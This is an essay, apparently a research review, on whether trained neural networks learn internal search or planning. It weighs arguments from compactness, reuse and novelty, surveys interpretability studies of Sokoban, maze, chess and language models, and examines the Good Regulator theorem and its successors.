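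Sometimes the system does have to store its surroundings, such as a network of roads. Suppose the network has 1,000 places, each with four roads of equal length, and the roads join places in no pattern. A traveller could carry a table of which road to take next from each place to reach a given destination. Specifying one of four roads takes 2 bits, so the table takes about 2,000 bits for one destination, and tables for all destinations take about 2 million bits.

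Alternatively, she could carry a map. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 1,000 places, so listing the four neighbours of every place takes 40,000 bits. With the 4,000-bit search program, the total is 44,000. The map and program together are smaller than the table only once she has more than about 20 destinations.

The map takes much more work to use than the table, which needs only one lookup at each junction. A search that spreads outwards from the start reaches the nearest places first, so it will reach about 500 places on average before it finds a random destination. If she doesn't remember the rest of the route, she has to search again at the next junction.

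*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) proves that this kind of trade-off is hard to avoid. A planning problem is a compact description of a graph, and a plan is a path through that graph. The paper shows that plans don't generally have compact descriptions from which a system can read off the actions efficiently, although in some restricted cases they do. A route can always be described briefly as "whatever a search of this map would return", but using that description requires doing the search.

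Now suppose the same 1,000 places form a grid of 25 rows and 40 columns, and the traveller knows the row and column of both her position and her destination. She can follow a simple rule: move along her row to the destination's column, then along that column to the destination. This always gives a shortest route.

| | Storage | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Table of next steps | About 2 million bits | One lookup |
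| Map and search program | About 44,000 bits | About 500 places on average |
| Rule (grid only) | Perhaps a few hundred bits | At most two comparisons |

The rule is better than the table and the map on both counts. It also works for all 1,000 destinations, so a variety of goals doesn't by itself favour search. But the rule depends on the grid being regular. If someone closes a north–south road, a traveller who steps one column east to get around it will be in the wrong column, and the rule will send her straight back. A search would find a way around as soon as she deleted the road from her map.

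David Chapman made a similar point against Ginsberg in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. He described Blockhead, a program that efficiently solved a problem Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal plans. Blockhead resembled one of the systems Ginsberg had criticised as approximately universal plans.

Neural networks can also learn something like the grid's coordinates for themselves. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on graphs in which many separate arms lead out from a centre. Given the far end of an arm, the network had to name the arm's first node. A network with only a list of links to consult would have to work back through six to ten of them. The networks learned every link, and the first node for 75% of the arms. They could then name the first node of the remaining arms, in some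 cases with 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

This seems to be because the networks gave similar internal representations to nodes on the same arm. They can then find the first node in one step, by picking the candidate most similar to the end node. This method uses neither a table of routes nor a search along links.

The result also challenges compactness as an explanation of what networks learn. For graphs like these, a plain list of links is at most twice as complex as the geometric arrangement, and sometimes no more complex. The list is also easier to find. On small graphs, gradient descent could store it in two steps, but the geometry took about a hundred. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why networks learn the geometry anyway.

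### Reusing one procedure

A program that could only search for the exit of a maze would satisfy both deferral and compactness, so neither requires a search to accept many goals. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives a reason to expect a search that does. Searching for solutions to subproblems is often useful, and each subproblem has a different goal. Suppose most good routes to the exit pass through one of five doors. At 4,000 bits per copy, a system with the goal built into its search procedure would need 24,000 bits for six copies, one for each door and one for the exit, while a system that takes the goal as an input would need only one copy.

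This argument relies on problems having subproblems of the same kind and on the system being able to run one procedure several times. In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer has its own weights, so a second run needs a second copy of the procedure in later layers, which removes the saving. A recurrent network could reuse a single copy, but it won't necessarily do so, and the recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained learned addition twice.

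The range of goals may also be narrow. In a maze, all the subgoals are places, so recursion favours a procedure that can find a route to any place, but not one that can also arrange housing or settle a dispute. A person planning a real journey has to find money, free time and someone to look after a pet. The argument therefore supports general-purpose search more strongly when the tasks have varied subproblems.

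Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way that reuse could lead to search. People often search for good plans, so a system that predicts people's behaviour may have to reason about how they search. It could then use the same process to choose its own actions. This could apply even if the task isn't explicitly about people, as long as people produced the training data. But predicting a good chess player's move doesn't necessarily require search, because a system can learn which moves good players make in certain kinds of positions.

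### Situations that never came up before

Thane Ruthenis made another argument in a comment on Wentworth's essay, and Wentworth agreed that it was important and that the essay had missed it. Agents in the real world often face problems unlike any they have met, so they can't have memorised even roughly correct responses. If failure is fatal, Ruthenis argued, this creates a direct pressure towards generality, not just a bias. The pressure is stronger if the whole environment is new, and he suspects that this is how human intelligence arose. He added that machine learning already does something similar by not repeating training examples.

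In the road network, closing one road changes the map's entries for two places. The table has about a million entries spread over 2,000 roads, so on average about 500 entries send the traveller down the closed road, and she gets stuck if nobody corrects them.

How strongly this favours search depends on how often new situations occur and how harmful failure is. Suppose the energy a brain uses for search reduces an animal's offspring by 1%. Selection would then favour search if one animal in 50 meets a new situation that would kill it without search, but not if only one in 200 does. An animal might also save most of this energy by using habits for familiar problems and searching only when those habits fail.

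A trained network can fail on a new problem even if it has seen all the necessary pieces. Wang, Shen and colleagues (*ALPINE*, 2024) trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes through a fixed graph. The networks learned which places are neighbours and which places had appeared on routes to each destination. They did much worse when they had to join two known routes. An example is going from A to E when the training routes included A–B–C and C–D–E, but no route to E passed through B.

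Wang and colleagues' analysis of a simplified one-layer Transformer helps explain why. To choose the next place, the model scores each candidate on how well it follows the current place and how well it suits the destination, then adds the two scores. If no training route to E passes through B, gradient descent keeps lowering B's score as a step towards E, so the model learns to avoid a step it will later need.

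This isn't evidence against Ruthenis's argument, because the difficult requests came after training, when failing them could no longer change the network. But it does show that the novelty has to occur during selection. Even then, new examples favour search only if no rule learned from earlier examples covers them.

### The case against inner search

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that the compactness argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Description length, the length of the shortest program that does a job, doesn't measure how long the program takes to run. He suggests that the shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. Sorting ten different items this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

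According to Vendrov, human programmers favour short programs because their own time is usually worth more than the computer's. He describes gradient descent, by contrast, as adjusting the parameters of a computation with fixed limits, for instance at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Search would use some of this computation and memory, which could otherwise go towards a better policy that doesn't search.

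Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers, because it would favour working out useful heuristics during training. They also conjectured that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a mesa-optimizer.

#### Fixed depth

The limit on serial steps is a serious problem for a search that examines 500 places one after another, but it matters less if the network can examine many places at once. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified Transformer with L layers can report which points are connected in every graph where connected points are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. If its attention weights can't be negative, it will fail on some graphs with longer distances. Opposite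 corners of the 25-by-40 grid are 63 steps apart, so three layers wouldn't be enough, but four would.

A network that can represent a general method won't necessarily learn it. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer Transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but got almost none right on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. The longest distance in these chains, nine steps, is within the limit for two layers.

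According to the analysis of the simplified Transformer, the problem comes from the training data. Training on graphs with distances beyond the limit favours a shortcut, guessing that two points are connected if both have many links, while training on graphs within the limit favours the general method. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the limit, both the simplified and the ordinary Transformers learned the general method. Reporting whether two points are connected isn't the same as planning a route, but the result suggests that making tasks too hard for the network to solve properly can favour heuristics.

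Fixed depth also limits computation only within a single pass through the network. Ye and colleagues cite work showing that Transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps and use them in later passes.

#### Small weights and short descriptions

Another objection, from Vendrov, is that weight decay favours small weights, not short descriptions. For example, a thousand weights of size 0.01 with random signs have squares that add up to 0.1, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours the thousand weights, even though their signs alone take 1,000 bits to describe and the single weight takes only a few.

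One reply is that gradient descent favours short descriptions indirectly, because simple behaviours take up more of the parameter space. Vendrov's counterexample is a model consisting of a single square matrix of parameters. A matrix that discards some of its input is simpler in a sense, but a random matrix almost never does this, and a typical one has no description shorter than the list of its entries. The reply therefore needs extra assumptions, though these may still hold for neural networks, where many different parameter settings can compute the same function.

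Vendrov allows for exceptions. Gradient descent might select for search in randomised mazes, which have few regularities for a shortcut to exploit. Evolution might favour search more generally because genes specify brains only indirectly, which puts pressure on the description to be short. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about genes. A commenter doubted that this could explain so much, since search seems central to what people can do. Vendrov replied that language and imitation explain human success better than individual problem-solving does. He gave AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, as an example of strong performance without search, since it very probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

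### What changed Vendrov's mind

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Lucius Bushnaq replied to the point about small weights that he had some mathematics suggesting small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent. In a network with more parameters than it needs, an optimum is broader when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. Bushnaq thought this sounded like a measure of complexity, though he wasn't sure it was description length.

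Bushnaq then connected this to penalties on weights. If a network passes less information between its parts, it will tend to have fewer independent features. A penalty on squared weights might discourage passing information, as a connection cost does, and so lead to simpler networks. He hadn't formalised this step, and was only guessing that the penalty would work like the connection costs in his group's experiments. Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if the two pressures were roughly equivalent.

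Even if Bushnaq is right, his reply doesn't address the resources needed to run a search. A preference for fewer features could also favour a simple rule, such as the one for the grid.

A different argument did move Vendrov substantially towards expecting training to select for something like A*, despite its computational overhead. He called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics, such as problem relaxation, a strong reason to expect this. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only in recurrent networks, and he continued to reject the compactness argument for the machine learning of the time.

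He had good reason to be persuaded by this, because his main objection was that search uses too much computation, and good heuristics reduce it. On the complete grid, A* can go almost straight to its destination if it estimates the remaining distance by counting rows and columns, but the simple rule works there too. In the irregular network, the rule fails, but there may also be no easily computed estimate to guide the search. Search has the clearest advantage between these extremes, for example on a grid with enough closed roads that simple rules fail but few enough that the estimate is still useful.

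### The assumptions behind the arguments

The road network also helps to show what the arguments assume.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Goals vary | For fewer than about 20 destinations, the table is smaller than the map |
| Goals share structure | If each destination had its own road network, the traveller would need a map for each |
| Relevant information is available at run time | A traveller who can't tell where she is can't use the map |
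| There is enough computation per decision | If she can examine only ten places, she will rarely find a route |
| The architecture can express search | A system that can only store a separate answer for each input can't search the map |
| Something favours compactness | If memory is free, the table's speed makes it the better choice |

Deferral and novelty could favour search even if memory were unlimited, because they concern situations for which selection hasn't produced a good response. Compactness matters when selection could have produced the responses but storing them would take too much space. Each argument also requires that no simple rule does nearly as well as search.

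Selection also has to reach search through small changes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimization algorithm may be useless until a large part of it is in place. A traveller with half a map and no way to compare routes may do no better than one with neither, whereas each correct entry in a table of stored responses helps her immediately. Gradient descent and natural selection could therefore settle on stored responses even when a complete search would do better. Search might still develop gradually if looking one step ahead helps and looking two steps ahead helps a little more. Memory between steps would make this easier, because the system could save intermediate results instead of finishing the whole search before it acts.

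## Do trained systems contain search?

Some trained networks contain a form of search, but the best-understood examples each work in a single game. In Sokoban and chess, researchers have found plans inside networks that nobody programmed to plan, and have changed the networks' moves by editing those plans. Language models can be given much more varied goals, but the clearest evidence that they search is in the text they write rather than in the internal computation that produces each word.

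### Thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to play Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for its results without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure.

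Their network kept a set of numbers for every square of the board and updated them three times before each move. It solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Although it had trained on levels with four boxes, it did only 3.5% worse with seven. It also did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by making it wait for up to ten steps at the start.

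A lookup table can't explain these results. On a board with 40 open squares, there are 91,390 ways to place four boxes and as many ways to place four targets. The player can stand on any of the 36 squares without a box, so this one board has about 300 billion positions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of the network for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their copy has only 1.29 million parameters.

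It is harder to rule out that the network follows a set of good rules rather than searching. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, and some calculations that aren't searches also improve with extra time. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it planned.

### Reading and editing the plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning with linear probes, simple formulas that read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network must have worked out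 much of the information. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, even though nothing on the board had changed.

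To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. The network normally took the short route. They then edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long route. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after an edit to each of its three layers. For comparison, the researchers made edits of similar size in random directions.

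| Layer | Player's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand, and most were simple. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels from a standard collection. A probe correctly read at least 90% of the box moves 50 steps before they happened. Editing a box's planned direction changed the network's move as intended 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% if an edit counted as successful when it worked for any alternative direction that didn't immediately ruin the level. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing.

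They also found that the network sometimes gained extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles came in the first five steps of a level, when its plans were often still poor, and the plans improved faster during circles than at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. In levels that it could solve only with this wait, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

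### Does the network compare plans?

A network can improve a plan without comparing it with others. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore used the word "search" only for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates them and picks the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network didn't do this. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and extra time didn't help the network most on the levels where the A* search algorithm had to explore the most positions.

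A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's numbers for each square include some that stand for a movement in a particular direction. A high "right" value on a square, for example, means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. These values form a plan in four steps:

1. The image of the board starts short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
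2. Learned connections extend each piece a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour going straight, and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
4. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing these route values reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for erasing the rest of its stored values. The network had more route values than other values, but when the researchers erased equal numbers of each, erasing route values still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

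The last step compares alternatives. In a level with two equally good routes, the network represented both at once, and then the slightly stronger representation suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both stayed active. This is good evidence against the tentative 2024 conclusion, at least if partial plans count.

However, the network doesn't seem to calculate how long each route is. It tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner. If each end grows by one square per update, a 6-square route is complete after three updates and a 10-square route after five. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. An ordinary breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest places before any farther ones, also finds short routes without scoring complete plans, so the lack of scoring isn't a reason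 to deny that the network searches. But what the network does might not count as search to someone who, like Vendrov, requires explicit evaluation.

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found an "agentic" mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained agent that pursues a goal through its own internal planning. They treat the route values as something like a learned estimate of how good each move is. The claim is reasonable for the goal of getting boxes onto targets, which the network represents by their locations. But the preference for short routes comes from how the search runs, not from anything the network represents as a goal.

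### One kind of goal

The Sokoban network can be retargeted in a limited sense. It makes a new plan if someone moves the targets, but it has no way to receive a different kind of goal, such as pushing every box into a corner. The edits by Bush and colleagues changed its route but not its goal.

Its planning carries over to some unfamiliar boards. Bush and colleagues show that it forms plans on levels with extra boxes and on levels where walls appear or disappear during play. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final stage, which only fitted boards of one size, and it then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions than those it had trained on. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 on, however much extra time it had. Extra time evidently helps only while the network can maintain the whole route. In the 2025 study, making the connections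 that extend routes 1.4 times as strong allowed it to solve a 40 by 40 level.

So the network does search, but its search is narrow and built around routes on a grid. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network without recurrence, so similar networks may plan in other settings. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

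*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) tests retargeting more directly, in a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 sets of activations that tracked the position of the cheese. By editing these activations, they could often send the network to a square of their choice, but this worked less well for squares far from its usual path to the corner.

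This is partial retargeting, because the edits changed one of the network's goals but left its attraction to the corner in place. It is also weak evidence of search, because a network drawn towards whatever its cheese activations marked could respond the same way without first working out a route.

### Look-ahead in chess

Like AlphaZero, the chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search and trains the network to match the search's results. Without the tree search, the network still plays well, with a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. Vendrov doubted that such networks search by themselves.

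*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version couldn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To choose the knight move by looking ahead, the network needs some information about the rook move.

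The network processes each square of the board separately and passes information between squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the resulting activations. They then copied the activations for a single square into the network as it processed the original position. If this disrupted the network's choice of move, that square's original activations had held information the network used to make the choice.

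The square where the player's *next* move would land, such as h4 for the rook, was unusually important. Disrupting it at one of the later layers was typically equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the equivalent reduction was only to about 37%.

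The researchers also identified a connection that carries information from the square where the later move lands to the square where the first move lands. It is a single number among about 1.5 million of its type, but setting it to zero had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

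This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

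In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network on evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program, and had it choose moves without tree search. It played very well, which shows that a program can do so without *external* search. But as Jenner and colleagues point out, the Ruoss network is similar to Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead internally.

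### When caution overrides the right answer

A network that contains look-ahead may not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. By comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by similar criteria.

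Look-ahead still seemed to be working in the puzzles the network got wrong. The landing square of the next move had an unusually large effect, and a probe could still read that move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers put more weight on safety than the earlier ones did.

Sandmann and colleagues then edited the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's moves. The edited network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

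The explanation is plausible, but this experiment probably makes it look stronger than it is. Chess puzzles reward bold moves far more often than normal games do, so almost any change that makes the network play more boldly should help. With the same edit, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the ordinary set that it had never solved at any layer, so the edit did more than remove an obstacle to answers the network had already found.

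The training objective didn't reward these mistakes. When the researchers ran the tree search that produces Leela's training examples, its preferred move was correct in 99.4% of the puzzles. Such positions probably almost never came up in training. Caution is a good rule in the games that did, so there was little selection pressure for the network to learn the rare exceptions. A network can therefore contain both search and heuristics, and the heuristics can sometimes override the search.

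Leela's look-ahead is harder to retarget than the Sokoban network's planning. Its input describes the board but not a goal, so changing the input can't redirect it toward losing the game or trapping a particular piece. It also can't use more computation on a hard position, because a single pass through its layers always takes the same number of steps.

### Collections of heuristics

Other networks do well on tasks that seem to call for a general procedure, but they don't learn one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked at language models answering simple arithmetic questions and found many neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and favour some of the possible answers. For example, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 89 while another favours answers that end in 4. Together they pick out 84, though neither can do the sum.

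Arithmetic doesn't need search, so this finding isn't direct evidence against search in trained systems. But it shows that answering many different questions correctly is weak evidence of a single general method. Sandmann and colleagues place their chess results between this finding and the studies of learned planning, because Leela's network contains both an algorithm and heuristics that compete with it.

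Finding a path through a network of links is closer to the kind of problem search is meant to solve. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small Transformers on this task with practically unlimited examples. With a suitable mix of examples, the Transformers learned a general method. For each point, they stored the set of points reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets into larger ones. If each layer doubles the distance covered, five layers are enough for paths of 32 steps.

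This method is retargetable within its domain, since the destination is part of the input. But the Transformers had more trouble learning it as the graphs got larger, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out their steps solved the problem. The study is therefore evidence that training can find a general method for one kind of problem, but may fail to when the problems are large.

Search also needs a way to predict what each option leads to. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the underlying rules. They trained a model on planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions well. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, it didn't apply Newton's law of gravity and seemed to rely on rules of thumb that suited particular cases.

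A planner with such a model might choose well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. However, the study examined how a model adapts to new tasks, and a network can plan with a rough or partial model. For example, the connections that extend routes in the Sokoban network encode the effect of moving one square in each direction, which is enough for much of its planning.

### Planning a rhyme

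Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, sometimes represents possible rhyming words before it starts a line of a poem. The model produces text one piece at a time, so it could instead leave the rhyme until the end of the line. When they gave it a first line ending in "grab it", activations for "rabbit" and "habit" were present before it wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

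Suppressing the activations for "rabbit" made the model write a line that ended in "habit". Inserting "green" instead made it write a line that led naturally to "green". The model had therefore selected a word in advance and adjusted the rest of the line to reach it.

The experiment with "green" is a small case of retargeting, because the researchers changed the goal and the model found a new way to reach it. Two candidate endings were also present in the model at once. But the results don't show whether the model compared different ways to reach the chosen word or simply let that word influence each word it wrote. The only goals tested were words at the end of a line.

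It is also unclear how common this planning is. Taufeeque and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations rely on effects measured on particular prompts, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to any input. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it wrote the rhymes without planning them. On programming problems, the model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the problems were similar.

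There is evidence that some language models plan towards a nearby target within a single pass on some tasks. It doesn't yet show that they have a search procedure they can apply to many kinds of goal.

### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out many steps before they answer, and these steps often look like a search. Suppose a model has to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9, using each once. It might write that 6 + 9 is 15 and that 15 × 4 is 60, which is too large. It might then go back and write that 36 − 6 is 30, which leaves the easier problem of making 36 from 4 and 9.

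Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used number puzzles of this type to study how such behaviour develops. They looked for four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They then trained two small language models with the same reinforcement learning. A Qwen model, which already showed these habits, improved much more than a Llama model, which mostly lacked them.

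The Llama model caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples that contained the habits. Examples with wrong solutions worked about as well, so the improvement apparently came from the habits rather than from correct answers.

Written reasoning meets more of the criteria for search than anything else in this section. The partial plans are in the text, and the model can reject one, try another, and reason for longer if the problem is hard. Written reasoning also fits Wentworth's definition best, because the user can state almost any goal in ordinary language. The number puzzles test only a narrow range of goals, but a reasoning model can use the same four habits to plan a journey or find a fault in a program.

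But this search may be carried out by the network and its text together, rather than by a component of the network. Each pass through the network only has to produce the next small piece of text, and the text stores the intermediate results. A pass might follow a simple rule such as "if the last result is too large, go back", which wouldn't be a search by itself. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper can do a calculation that she couldn't do in her head. Sandmann and colleagues compare a reasoning model to Leela because, in both, a network proposes steps for a search that takes place largely outside any single pass, and training can then teach the network to imitate the successful steps.

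The written steps also have to affect the final answer. If a researcher changes an intermediate number in the text and the answer changes to match, the model is using what it wrote. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it some other way, and the text is poor evidence of how.

The experiments by Gandhi and colleagues also suggest where this ability comes from. Reinforcement learning rewarded both models for correct answers, but it led to effective search only in models that had already picked up the habits from text. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, which contains many examples of people checking their work and trying again. In these small models, selection for performance seems to have mainly strengthened an existing way of searching rather than created a new one.

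## What do the proved theorems establish about modules and search?

A theorem could show that every capable agent has to plan, which studies of particular trained networks can't. Several theorems assume that an agent performs well and derive what it must contain, but so far they establish only what information it must hold. An agent could satisfy all of them without having separate parts or searching.

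### The Good Regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that controlling a system requires a model of it. If so, they argued, a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same.

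According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators takes one fixed action in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h. If a regulator varied between actions with different outcomes in the same state, it could make the outcome more predictable by shifting towards whichever outcome was already more common. For example, if the two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time, a shift to 70% and 30% lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. The best regulators therefore never mix actions that have different outcomes in the same state. Some may still mix actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call these regulators "unnecessarily complex".

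The weak point is the definition of a model, which includes any such function h. Suppose a watchman has to keep a gate in a predictable state, and the gate stays shut as long as he leaves it locked. He leaves it locked whoever arrives, so the entropy is zero. His response is a constant function of who arrives, so by this definition he is a model of the visitors even if he never observes them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object to the theorem on these grounds in *General agents contain world models*. Thobani (2024) similarly argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the definition is far too permissive, because it covers systems that use no internal model. Even *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, which calls the result worth knowing, says people dispute whether the original paper shows what its title claims.

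Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point to many artificial systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They defend a different form of the intuition that regulation requires a model, by showing that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. But this result is about which interpretations are available, so it doesn't tell us how the agent works.

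### A choice that arrives later

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repairs the theorem in stages. He first replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the regulator's goal and allows its observations to be imperfect. The simplest optimal regulator's action then depends on its observations only through the posterior, which is the probability of each system state given those observations. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also drops the assumption that the state and the action completely determine the outcome. These versions show only that the regulator behaves *as if* it first calculated the posterior, and a list of instructions could produce the same behaviour without that calculation.

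In the main repair, the regulator first makes some observations and stores a summary of them, M. Later information then determines which decision problem it faces, and it must choose its action using only M and that later information.

Suppose a woman hears a weather forecast in the morning, and in the evening someone offers her a bet on rain. If the bet is always at even odds, she only has to remember whether rain is more likely than not. But if the odds can vary, she has to distinguish a 60% forecast from a 70% one, because a ticket that costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if it rains is worth buying at 70% but not at 60%. If remembering takes effort, she also shouldn't store anything beyond the probability, such as which channel she was watching.

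In general, the later information must be varied enough that any two different posteriors have different best answers in at least one decision problem. Wentworth proves that if the regulator also plays optimally and stores as little information as possible, M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. The watchman's constant policy no longer counts as a model, because the regulator has to carry specific information from the first round to the second.

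This is closer to a result about structure, but it partly assumes that structure. The set-up already includes a store, M, that separates the early observations from the later decision, so the theorem describes what passes through M but doesn't explain why an agent would have such a store. The correspondence also doesn't determine the format, as Wentworth notes. The woman could write the probability as a percentage or in a private code.

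The theorem doesn't prove that neural networks trained in complex environments will build and use internal models, because ordinary training rarely reaches an exact optimum and usually doesn't penalize the amount of information a network stores.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. They don't assume that the agent has a separate memory or minimises anything. They do assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must also never change. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and the depth of a sequence is the number of subgoals in it.

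Suppose an action in a certain state opens a door with an unknown probability p. The agent has to try the door ten times, and its first move commits it to the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. A good agent picks the more likely result. If p is 0.7, it should choose "more than r" when r is 6 or less and "at most r" when r is 7 or more. Someone who tests every value of r and sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that p is between about 0.645 and 0.741.

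Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for regret. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal up to depth n. The procedure then recovers each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error is at most about 0.07 when P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101. The same bound holds for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate if n is 901. Greater depth tightens the bound because long sequences of attempts magnify small differences in probability. If an agent only has to be optimal for goals about the next state, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

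The paper also tests the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

#### The same answers from a table

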